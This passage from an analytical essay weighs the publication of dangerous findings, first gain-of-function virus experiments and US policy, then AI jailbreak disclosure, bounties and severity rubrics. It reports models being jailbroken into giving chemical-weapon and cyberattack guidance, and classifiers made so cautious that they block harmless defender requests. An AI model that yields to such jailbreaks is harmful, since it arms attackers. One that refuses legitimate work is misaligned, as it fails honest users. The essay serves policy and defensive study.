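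By then the dispute had publicised part of what the board first wanted to withhold. Anyone who followed the news knew that two laboratories had made H5N1 spread between mammals, and that experts found this frightening enough to argue about for months. Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts at secrecy often have this effect. Leaving out the details could still make the idea harder to carry out, but it could no longer hide it.

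### Warning or recipe

In 2001 a group of Australian researchers published a comparable but unexpected result. They had modified a mousepox virus as a possible way to control mouse populations, and it killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, which killed about 30 per cent of its victims before vaccination eradicated it. People feared that the same change might let a reintroduced smallpox virus escape the vaccine.

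Lewis and colleagues recount that the Australian government thought publication was safer because another group might make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Stories also circulated of researchers who had thrown out their virus stocks after an alarming result and published nothing. If the stories are true, those researchers left others to make the same discovery by accident.

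Other experts valued the paper as a warning to governments that a smallpox vaccine might not be enough, and credited it with prompting work on drugs. The United States approved the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, in 2018, seventeen years after the paper. The paper deserves only part of the credit, because the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, which killed five people, also led Congress to spend heavily on biological defence.

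People who saw the paper as a recipe for altering a deadly virus thought the journal should have rejected it, because the information could only endanger the public. A second group at the same Australian institution argued that nobody should have done the experiment, because the result was predictable. If they were right, skilled attackers and careful scientists could both have predicted it, so the attackers would have learned little from the paper and the scientists would have had less need of its warning.

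No editor could have removed the dangerous detail from the 2001 mousepox paper without also removing its warning, because scientists can avoid a dangerous change only if they know which change it is. The danger at the time was limited mainly because an attacker would also have needed smallpox, which only two laboratories in the world officially keep. Lewis and colleagues still judge that the paper needed a stronger justification than a paper on a new botulinum toxin, because a modified smallpox could threaten civilisation and the finding supplied a large part of what an attacker would need.

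### The defenders' argument

The case for experiments like Fouchier's assumes that they identify changes that would make a virus more dangerous, that people who monitor the virus can look for those changes in nature, and that early detection leads to vaccines or drugs that arrive sooner. All three must be true, because knowing which changes to look for doesn't protect anyone if monitoring misses them or nobody acts on the warning.

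The experiments did identify dangerous mutations. According to Lewis and colleagues, all the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in natural strains, though not all in the same strain, which made the result relevant outside the laboratory. The experiments also showed that a mutated H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals, which some virologists had doubted. But results in ferrets may not apply to people, the virus may evolve differently in nature, and a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus. Colin Russell and colleagues concluded in *Improving Pandemic Influenza Risk Assessment* (2014) that nobody could yet reliably predict from a flu virus's genetic sequence whether it would cause a pandemic. A new strain with a known dangerous mutation is therefore a reason for concern, but a strain without one could still be dangerous.

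Monitoring works only if somebody collects samples from the right animals and sequences them quickly. The best example of success comes from Cambodia, where H5N1 strains infected people in 2013. In *Influenza Gain-of-Function Experiments* (2014), Stacey Schultz-Cherry and colleagues, many of them at laboratories that advise the World Health Organization on flu vaccines, wrote that knowledge from such experiments had helped them assess those strains and decide which to prepare a vaccine against. They use the findings in their work, so they know what helps them, but their field's funding was in question.

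The H5N1 outbreak in American dairy cattle has been a larger test. The Department of Agriculture confirmed the virus in cows in March 2024, after farmers and vets noticed sick animals giving less milk. Later genetic analysis suggested the virus had been spreading among cattle for about four months by then. A list of dangerous mutations did not help during those months, because hardly anyone was testing cows for flu.

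The list was useful once there were virus samples to check against it. When a dairy worker in Texas fell ill, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compared his virus with changes that earlier research had linked to spread in mammals. It found one, but none that would help the virus attach to cells in the human nose and throat, and it continued to rate the risk to the public as low. That assessment was right for the period up to the middle of 2025, by which time the United States had recorded 70 human cases and no known spread between people. But the CDC also knew about such changes from other research, including studies of strains that had infected people and experiments on single proteins. Nobody has shown how much worse its assessment would have been without the ferret experiments.

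Evidence that this research leads to vaccines or drugs is even weaker. Laboratories choose vaccine strains mainly by which viruses are circulating and how well existing vaccines match them. The US government ordered 4.8 million doses of H5 vaccine in 2024 because the virus was infecting cattle and farm workers, which it would have known without any list of mutations. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson (2026) asks supporters of dangerous gain-of-function work to name a single case in which it has helped develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. He was answering Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff, who had written in the *Baltimore Sun* that knowing how genetic changes make microbes more or less virulent is essential to detecting and treating dangerous diseases.

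Wain-Hobson replies that Lipkin and Fischhoff confuse the disputed experiments with gain-of-function research in general. Manufacturers routinely alter flu viruses to grow better in eggs. This is a gain of function that helps them make vaccine, but it does not make the virus spread between people. The choice of a Cambodian strain comes closest to the example he wants. It shows that the findings can influence a decision about vaccines, but not that people got a better vaccine or got one sooner.

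### Safer ways to learn the same thing

In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Alison Galvani argued that even a real benefit would not justify a dangerous experiment if a safer one offered most of it. Their standard came from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments that followed the trials of Nazi doctors, which require that an experiment's benefits be unobtainable by other means. Their alternatives include computer models, experiments on single viral proteins, and comparisons of strains that have adapted to people with strains that have not. They also thought money would save more lives if spent on better vaccines and treatments that work against many strains.

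Supporters of the ferret experiments answer that studying a protein in a dish cannot show whether a whole virus will spread through the air between animals. This is true, and virologists disagreed about that question before 2011. But much of the later work has not needed a contagious virus. In 2024 a group at Scripps Research in California used only the cattle virus's surface protein, which cannot infect anybody, to study how the virus might come to attach to human cells. They found that the virus differed in this respect from older strains, so monitoring needs new research as the virus evolves, and safer methods can provide at least some of it.

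These methods are safer only in that they cannot start an outbreak by accident. A paper about a single protein still shows readers which changes matter, and an accurate one may help an attacker about as much as a paper about a whole virus. Lipsitch and Galvani's argument is therefore much stronger against making dangerous viruses than against publishing research findings.

### Who could use the findings

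The critics' fear that a malicious reader would use the H5N1 papers also depends on premises that can be tested. Somebody must want to cause a pandemic, have the skill and equipment to use the papers, and be less able to cause one without them.

Few people would want to use a contagious flu virus as a weapon. It would soon reach the attacker's own country, so it would suit neither a state nor a group fighting for territory. A doomsday sect might not care. One such group, Aum Shinrikyo, had money, trained scientists and a determination to kill on a large scale, and it tried biological weapons before it turned to nerve gas. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a Tokyo building for several days, but they used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have fallen ill.

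Aum's failure fits a broader pattern. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied the sect alongside the Soviet and American weapons programmes and argued that much of the skill involved is tacit: people learn it by working beside someone who has it, and a document alone is not enough. DNA suppliers may also refuse a would-be attacker's suspicious order, though tests have found gaps in their screening.

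The need for tacit skill hinders novices, but not a trained virologist. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory that researched anthrax defences. A later review by the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove this. If the FBI was right, the attacker had the skills and materials through his job. Such a person may be in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", able to repeat an experiment but not to devise it.

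How much a paper helps also depends on what else an attacker lacks. Lewis and colleagues compare a weapon to a puzzle, in which a published finding is less dangerous when many other pieces are missing and most dangerous when it supplies the hardest one. They note that this piece may be a practical technique rather than an experimental result. They also warn that information can substitute for other resources, so an attacker who lacks skill or money may gain most from a paper that reduces the need for them. The H5N1 papers showed that the goal was achievable and roughly where to look. That would have saved a capable group a good deal of failed work, but an incapable group would still have lacked a laboratory.

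A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how small the risk of misuse must be for publication to reduce harm. Suppose that a natural H5N1 pandemic has a 1 per cent chance of starting each year. Experiments have a 30 per cent chance of identifying the changes the virus would undergo naturally, monitoring has a 20 per cent chance of catching those changes in time, and the warning would then prevent 10 per cent of the deaths. Under these assumptions, publication prevents 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.6 per cent, of the expected deaths. If a deliberate pandemic would kill as many people as a natural one, publication does net harm once it raises the yearly chance of an attack by more than 0.01 × 0.006, or about 1 in 17,000.

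If monitoring were four times as good, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 4,200. No deliberate pandemic has ever occurred, so no one can tell from the historical record whether the added risk is above either figure or far below both. Better monitoring is still the more useful thing to fund, because it makes sign reversal less likely and also catches dangerous strains that no experiment has predicted.

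### Estimates of accidents and of misuse

The best-known numbers in the dispute measure the risk of laboratory accidents, not attacks. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby started from the rate at which workers in American high-containment laboratories had caught the pathogens they handled, about 2 infections per 1,000 laboratory-years (one laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year). They used earlier modelling that gave a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one infection with a contagious flu virus would spread widely. Multiplying the two gives about a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. Since such a pandemic might kill between 20 million and 1.4 billion people, they put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

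At the same rate of infection, ten laboratories working for ten years would have about an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰) of infecting at least one worker. The highest estimate of deaths depends on the modified virus staying about as lethal as H5N1 appears to be among confirmed cases. That assumption is pessimistic, because doctors miss mild cases and Fouchier's ferrets survived. But even the lowest estimate, 2,000 deaths a year from one laboratory, would be hard to justify by the benefits described above.

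Fouchier replied in 2015, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, that average figures did not apply to his laboratory, which had a purpose-built containment system. Its workers were vaccinated, had access to antiviral drugs and would go into isolation after an exposure. By his calculation, an infection there would lead to further spread less than once in 33 billion years. His estimate is more than three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest.

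His precautions surely made an accident less likely than in an average laboratory, but the number is not credible. A result that small comes from multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails, which is correct only if the safeguards fail independently, and one mistake can defeat several at once. In 2014 the CDC discovered that one of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu virus with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory. People who believe they are handling a mild virus may skip many of the precautions they would take with H5N1.

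Both estimates measure the risk of accidents, not of attacks by people who read the papers. Publication could affect the risk of accidents only by encouraging other laboratories to repeat the work. A laboratory's risk of accidentally starting an outbreak ends when it no longer keeps the virus, but attackers can use a published finding for as long as the paper exists.

Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, assessed the risks of accidents and of misused information for the US government in its *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016). It mostly assessed accidents by comparing modified viruses with natural ones, and found that only a minority of the modifications it considered would make an accident worse. It treated theft and sabotage at laboratories separately from the misuse of information. It concluded that information from further gain-of-function studies of flu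 would add little risk, because researchers had already published the methods. More of the risk remained for coronaviruses, because less was public.

Supporters of publication can cite Gryphon's conclusion about flu to defend new papers, but it does not justify publishing the 2012 papers. Attackers had less to learn from new work in 2016 partly because the 2012 papers were already public. If each publication makes the next one look harmless, reviewers who consider papers one at a time may approve a series they would have rejected as a whole.

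### The US policy of 2026

The rules that followed the H5N1 dispute mostly required officials to review risky proposals rather than refuse them. The May 2024 version was the strictest. Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's approach, gave it an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), though he regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

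A year later Executive Order 14292 called for its replacement. Two days after the order, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American life science, stopped considering new grants for dangerous gain-of-function research, and in June it announced that it would suspend existing ones (Reason, 2025). The Department of Agriculture issued its own guidance (Kuiken, 2025). Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has long opposed such experiments, called the order a major step. Lipsitch supported it cautiously, while other experts thought its wording could stop low-risk studies with high potential benefit, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

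The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July, replaces the 2024 policy and the oversight described in earlier policies from 2012, 2014 and 2017. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere, and for life science research in "countries of concern" or with foreign institutions or people of concern, which officials are to list. Other risky research abroad can receive federal funding only after officials assess the threat and the institution's oversight.

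Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it both seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes and could cause "significant negative societal consequences". The table lists the outcomes in shortened form, with an example where one of the cases above, or a well-known one, fits.

| Outcome of concern | Example |
|---|---|
| Making the agent's effects more harmful | Mirror organisms, built from mirror images of natural molecules |
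| Disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine | The mousepox experiment |
| Making the agent resist drugs or other treatments, or evade detection | A drug-resistant strain |
| Making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread | The H5N1 experiments |
| Changing which hosts or tissues it infects | The H5N1 experiments |
| Making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it | |
| Creating or reviving an eradicated or extinct agent | The 1918 flu virus, which scientists rebuilt in 2005 |

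Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads the US government's new policy on dangerous gain-of-function research as barring work on mirror organisms, experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka, and the revival of the 1918 virus. Of these, the policy itself mentions only mirror organisms, in a footnote.

A second category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could produce one of the seven outcomes. It can still get federal money, but only after an independent board has checked that it will not become dangerous research. The scientist who leads a project must declare in writing whether it falls into either category. The board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project falls into neither, and a researcher or institution can lose federal life science funding for up to five years over a false declaration.

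The previous rules on dual-use research applied only to a list of organisms. Lewis and colleagues objected in 2018 that it was easy to imagine hazardous work outside such a list. The 2012 policy, for example, did not cover mousepox. The new policy covers any organism that can harm people, animals or plants, or damage things such as food and water. It also requires the lead scientist to stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours if an experiment unexpectedly produces one of the outcomes in a way that may meet the definition.

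Stopping an experiment does not remove what the scientist has already learned. If the policy had been in force in 2001, the Australian group would still have had to decide, after its last experiment, whether to publish. The policy is much less strict about publication. A project that goes through review needs a plan for limiting its risks, which can include telling journals about the work before submitting a paper. Institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security. Journals "should consider" special review procedures, and their editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the federal office for health emergencies, adds that the policy is not intended to impede publication of basic or applied research.

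The policy's definition of negative societal consequences includes information hazards, so funders can refuse a project partly because of what attackers could learn from it. The policy therefore controls dangerous knowledge mainly by preventing the experiments that would produce it. This is more reliable than trying to keep a finished result secret, but it gives little guidance on findings that already exist or that come from laboratories without federal funding.

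Computational research gets much more freedom. Federally funded researchers may model pathogens, or even design new ones with software, provided that no country, institution or person of concern takes part. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the government will monitor work that combines biology and AI but has not banned the use of AI in hazardous projects. The lighter treatment of computational work makes sense for accidents, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, but less sense for misuse, because a published design can reach an attacker even if its author never built it. Untested designs often fail, which protects people for now, but that protection will weaken as the models improve.

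### Objections to the policy

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected the day after the release. ASM (2026) supports strong oversight but argues that the definitions are too broad, the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is ambiguous, and the penalties are high. It expects the resulting ban to weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, went further and said she thought the government intended to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

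Supporters answer that the ban is narrow. The health department, HHS, says the policy preserves the development of vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. Biosafety Now's *Sun goes down on dangerous Gain of Folly research*, written about the executive order, quotes the virologist Michael Imperiale calling these experiments a "really tiny part" of research on infectious diseases. Wain-Hobson dismisses ASM's complaint about broad definitions because most of the seven categories come from a 2004 report by American experts. He also denies that the two kinds of research are hard to tell apart.

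ASM is right that the policy is ambiguous. Suppose experts give an experiment a 10 per cent chance of making a virus more transmissible. If that counts as a "substantial risk", the policy bars the experiment, but if it counts only as a non-trivial risk, the experiment goes to the review board. The policy does not define "substantial". It also describes the required risk plan as "not a plan on how to allow for" dangerous or potentially dangerous research, yet it lets potentially dangerous research go ahead after review. The seven categories are not new, but that does not answer the objection. Earlier policies used similar categories to decide what needed review, so a mistake at the boundary could delay a researcher's work but not end the funding.

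The penalties make the ambiguity worse. A scientist who wrongly declares a project safe may lose federal funding for five years, while one who abandons a harmless project loses only that project. Many will avoid projects near the boundary, and some useful research will go undone even though no official refused it. How much is lost depends on the guidance that funding agencies write. Lipsitch, who wants stricter controls, told *Science* that the policy could turn out to be anything from too permissive to too restrictive. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept projects already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until that guidance appeared. The policy required the guidance within 120 days, or by mid-November.

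Other objections are about accidents. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of ASM said the country should invest in facilities and training so that laboratories can do the research safely, rather than prohibit it. Better facilities would reduce the accident risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated, but not the risk of misuse. In Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), Gronvall argues that viruses evolving in nature are the greater danger. This argument applies to both risks. A large natural danger makes useful research more valuable, but it does not show that a particular experiment is useful or that its details need to be public.

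The policy also leaves privately funded research legal. Officials say stopping it would take new legislation, and for now they only encourage institutions without federal money to adopt similar oversight. Laboratories abroad that take no American money can also continue. If one of them published a finding like Fouchier's, attackers everywhere could read it, while American scientists who depend on federal grants might not be allowed to repeat the experiment to check the result.

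## Published AI jailbreaks and red-teaming findings

An AI company can respond to a new attack far sooner than a vaccine maker can respond to a new pathogen, so in that respect jailbreaks are more like software flaws. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can block a reported jailbreak for every user at once.

The potential harm from jailbreaks has grown as models have improved. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A jailbreak that defeats such safeguards matters more than one that makes a model swear. It matters most if it is universal, meaning it works across many harmful requests rather than one or a few.

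### How jailbreaks differ from software flaws

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. Unlike a software patch, a fix to a hosted model doesn't require users to install anything or let attackers compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

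But a jailbreak fix is often less complete than a software fix. A programmer can correct the faulty lines of a program, whereas a model learns from examples which requests to refuse. Classifiers, the separate AI systems that check requests and answers, also learn from examples. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, explains that no model learns the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests perfectly, so attackers can keep finding gaps. A developer that blocks a published prompt may leave a variant of it working.

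Developers can narrow the gaps by making models refuse more requests, but unlike most software patches, this makes the product less useful to honest users. Anthropic deliberately made the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, more cautious than those for its earlier models. As a result, they block some harmless requests, including some from people defending their own systems.

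Jailbreaks also have different victims. The React flaw put people who ran React servers at risk, and they could protect themselves once they heard about it. With a jailbreak, the attacker is the customer, and the victim may never have used the model and has no fix to install. The companies that host the models have to act, and there are few enough of them that a researcher could in principle tell each one privately. Swire's strongest reason for disclosure, that nobody can reach only the friendly users, is therefore much weaker for hosted models.

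One jailbreak method may also work on several companies' models. In software this happens when products share code, but AI models can share a weakness even if different companies built them. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, call such flaws transferable. An attacker who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will give it, so a fix by one company achieves little while an equally capable model remains vulnerable.

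### Arguments over publication

Supporters of publication argue that developers ignore private reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since recording a danger may create evidence for people who later sue. A public report makes it harder for the company to claim that it did not know about the danger.

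Published attacks also give defenders examples to train on. Some methods can reportedly block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. A large developer can collect examples through its own testers, so publication probably helps smaller developers and academic researchers more.

The public also has an interest in knowing how well safeguards work, since governments and customers rely on them. But people can learn this without seeing a working prompt. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. That result is enough to alarm a policymaker, and attackers learn little from it except that a search would succeed.

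The main argument against publishing a jailbreak prompt is that reusing it takes almost no skill, so cA in the formula is close to 1 for getting the model to answer. It may be much lower for the attack as a whole, because someone who gets instructions for a weapon must still follow them. A prompt that produces working attack code is therefore more dangerous when a novice uses it than one that produces laboratory advice, if the advice is only as good as what the novice could find elsewhere.

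A general method for finding jailbreaks takes more skill to use than a single prompt, but a developer cannot stop it by blocking one input. A researcher who publishes the method and omits the prompt therefore keeps novices from using the work but helps capable attackers for longer.

### Evidence of reuse and repair

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. They do not trace either group's methods to published research, and both groups could have learned from social media or by trial and error. The reports therefore show that attackers want jailbreaks, but not how much published findings helped them.

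In one test, researchers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Anyone could have started from the same material. Publication of these techniques had not led the developers of those two models to block them. But attackers already had so much to work with that another finding of the same kind might have added little.

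AISI's research is a harder case. In February 2026 it published a new general method for finding jailbreaks, which CNAS credits with starting a period in which they are easier to find. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that testers spent over 1,700 hours on its newest defences without finding a universal jailbreak. AISI's six-hour result on GPT-5.5 came two months after it published the method. The two tests involved different companies' models, so comparing them doesn't show how much the method helped. AISI's success also doesn't show that criminals could repeat it. But if any jailbreak research has helped attackers more than defenders, it is more likely to be a powerful method with no complete fix than a single prompt.

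The best evidence that jailbreak findings improve safeguards comes from findings reported privately. Anthropic paid four teams a total of $55,000 in a contest to defeat its classifiers. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* credits the participants' varied techniques with strengthening Claude's protections, though HackerOne has an interest in that claim because it ran the contest and sells such services. Even if the claim is right, the participants sent their findings to Anthropic, so the result supports reporting jailbreaks privately rather than publishing them.

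None of these accounts measures how often attackers reuse a published jailbreak, or whether developers fix published ones faster than privately reported ones. Kenna and Cyentia could study software exploits because monitoring systems recorded attacks on many companies. For hosted models, the equivalent records are users' requests, which only the developers hold. A developer could count how many accounts tried a published prompt in the month after its publication and how many got a harmful answer. Until developers release such counts, estimates of *A* for jailbreaks will be mostly guesswork, and estimates of *B* are not much better.

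### Reporting channels in 2026

As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Both companies pay for universal jailbreaks that extract information about biological threats. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000. OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward to $50,000 in July and made its programme permanent. Researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement to take part.

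These non-disclosure agreements are broad. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* applies its NDA to "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it, but need the company's consent to reveal any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". Anthropic is much less restrictive about ordinary security flaws. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), it supports researchers' right to publish such flaws, asks only to coordinate the timing, and promises never to stop anyone from reporting a similar flaw to another company.

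A company may consider a jailbreak resolved while variants of it still work, or while it still works on a rival's model. This is a reason to treat jailbreaks more strictly, and it can justify a lasting ban on publishing the full prompt. It is harder to justify a ban on disclosing that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the company took to fix it, because the public learns a good deal from these facts and attackers gain almost nothing.

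The agreements may also keep other companies from learning about a shared flaw, because they do not clearly allow a researcher to report it elsewhere. Some researchers refuse to sign them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Those who refuse may publish on social media instead, and a dishonest researcher may sell the flaw to criminals.

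Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form on which anybody can submit a universal biological jailbreak, and the company's 2025 policy invites reports of jailbreaks by email. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for biological or similar weapons. But neither Anthropic page gives a deadline for replying or explains when the finder may publish. The 2025 policy also excludes adversarial testing of models, so its promise not to sue researchers does not clearly protect people who find jailbreaks.

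OpenAI also has a public bounty for safety problems, but it excludes jailbreaks apart from occasional private campaigns, according to a company statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*. OpenAI's example of an excluded jailbreak is one that returns information anyone can find with a search engine. The company may still pay for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear remedy. Google (2023) similarly excluded harmful answers that were already available online. Both exclusions make sense when attackers could get the information anyway, but they do not justify rejecting a jailbreak that yields something new.

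Google excludes jailbreaks from its reward programme for AI flaws, although it encourages people to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It says fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers that people use the reporting tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they could mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint, but they could not describe the method they had used to get it, and nobody promised to act.

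They also dispute Google's reason, since developers can block some classes of jailbreak quickly. Google may be right about the underlying weakness, and they may be right about particular jailbreaks. If the supply of variants is nearly endless, as Rescorla suspected of software flaws, paying a bounty for each one may be poor value. Google could still accept detailed reports without paying, and it would need them even more if a full repair takes years.

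Meta and SpaceXAI also exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. SpaceXAI tells people who find jailbreaks to send them to the email address that Barton-Cooper used.

### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic pays only for jailbreaks that, by its "sole criteria and discretion", reveal substantial harmful information, and it grades them against an internal rubric. OpenAI also grades applicants against a rubric they cannot see. In Gleave's experience at FAR.AI, developers listen to findings but dispute their severity. A company that grades a jailbreak as minor pays less for it and avoids embarrassing news about its safeguards. But the company also knows its own systems best, and it cannot simply publish the biological questions it uses as a test.

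The dispute over Fable 5 showed what can happen without an agreed scale for jailbreak severity. Within days of the release, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model and obtained information useful for cyberattacks. According to CNAS, Anthropic called it a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the administration stressed the credibility of the partner who reported it. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it for everyone until July.

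Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic afterwards began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common rubric. The draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, rates jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. CNAS had proposed its own test in June. The table matches the factors in the rubric with those in the CNAS test.

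| What the factor measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the resulting help is | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily others can get or reproduce it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much effort turns it into an attack | Ease of weaponization | |
| Whether it works in long conversations or autonomous tasks | | Depth |

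Both scales factor publication into severity. Anthropic's draft gives a public method the full score for discoverability, and CNAS treats a published prompt as more widely available than a published technique. A jailbreak's severity rating can therefore rise once someone posts it, even if the model hasn't changed.

A jailbreak's severity can also fall as other tools gain the same capability. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak adds no capability and rates CJS-0.

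The draft gives a method a score of zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work "and/or" a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The confidentiality condition is a weakness because others may have found the same jailbreak even if the reporter tells no one. If it was easy to find, attackers may already be using it, and a low score would give the developer a poor reason to delay.

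Measuring capability gain against existing tools is also a problem when several models share a flaw. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Amazon found the Fable 5 behaviour in every leading model it tested, including its own. If so, the jailbreak may have given attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But if every company used its rivals' jailbroken models as the baseline, each could rate its own flaw as harmless, even though together they had made the capability available. It would be better to score a shared jailbreak once, against what attackers could do if all the companies fixed it.

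Under the draft, the final level can be higher than the calculated score but not lower. This prevents a developer from quietly downgrading an embarrassing result, but the developer can still choose low scores in the first place. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the draft and want similar scales for other dangers. They also want developers to publish their rubrics, let an independent expert hear appeals, and count any decisions that managers overrule.

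### Embargoes and a clearinghouse

Most of the proposed remedies come from coordinated disclosure. In March 2025 Longpre and Appel announced a paper by 34 authors that called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and bounties that cover safety as well as security. A report would name the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and list the policies it violates. It would also state how often the bad output appears. Software reports rarely need this figure, but AI reports do because the same prompt may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

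The paper also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to send each report to everyone who has to act on it and to set a delay before publication. It acknowledged that reporting a flaw before there is a fix is riskier when the flaw is transferable.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for narrower NDAs in the meantime. These would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a limited embargo. Researchers could also report to governments and other affected companies. Anthropic already accepts much of this for cybersecurity. Its channel for Fable 5 pays nothing, but anybody can use it without an NDA, publish at an agreed time and tell other vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure over Fable 5, since Anthropic has not offered the same terms for biological jailbreaks.

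Even a researcher who is free to tell every company about a flaw faces a lot of paperwork. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents in *FLARE-AI*, and consulted 49 experts. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. They found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

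Their tool, FLARE-AI, is meant to replace those forms with one. It has six required fields, produces a machine-readable report, and suggests which organisations should receive it. When the team released the tool in July 2026, it was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few of those organisations. One reporting pathway goes to the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated software disclosure since 1988. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how the center's staff can review a report and arrange disclosure among the affected vendors. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

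The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want would check who the submitters are, grade the jailbreaks, notify all the affected companies at the same time and set the embargo. Afterwards it would help finders publish and get credit, and it would release figures on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how quickly each company fixes them, which would supply part of the evidence now missing. But the developers would pay for the bounties and help write the grading standard, so the clearinghouse would need some protection from its funders.

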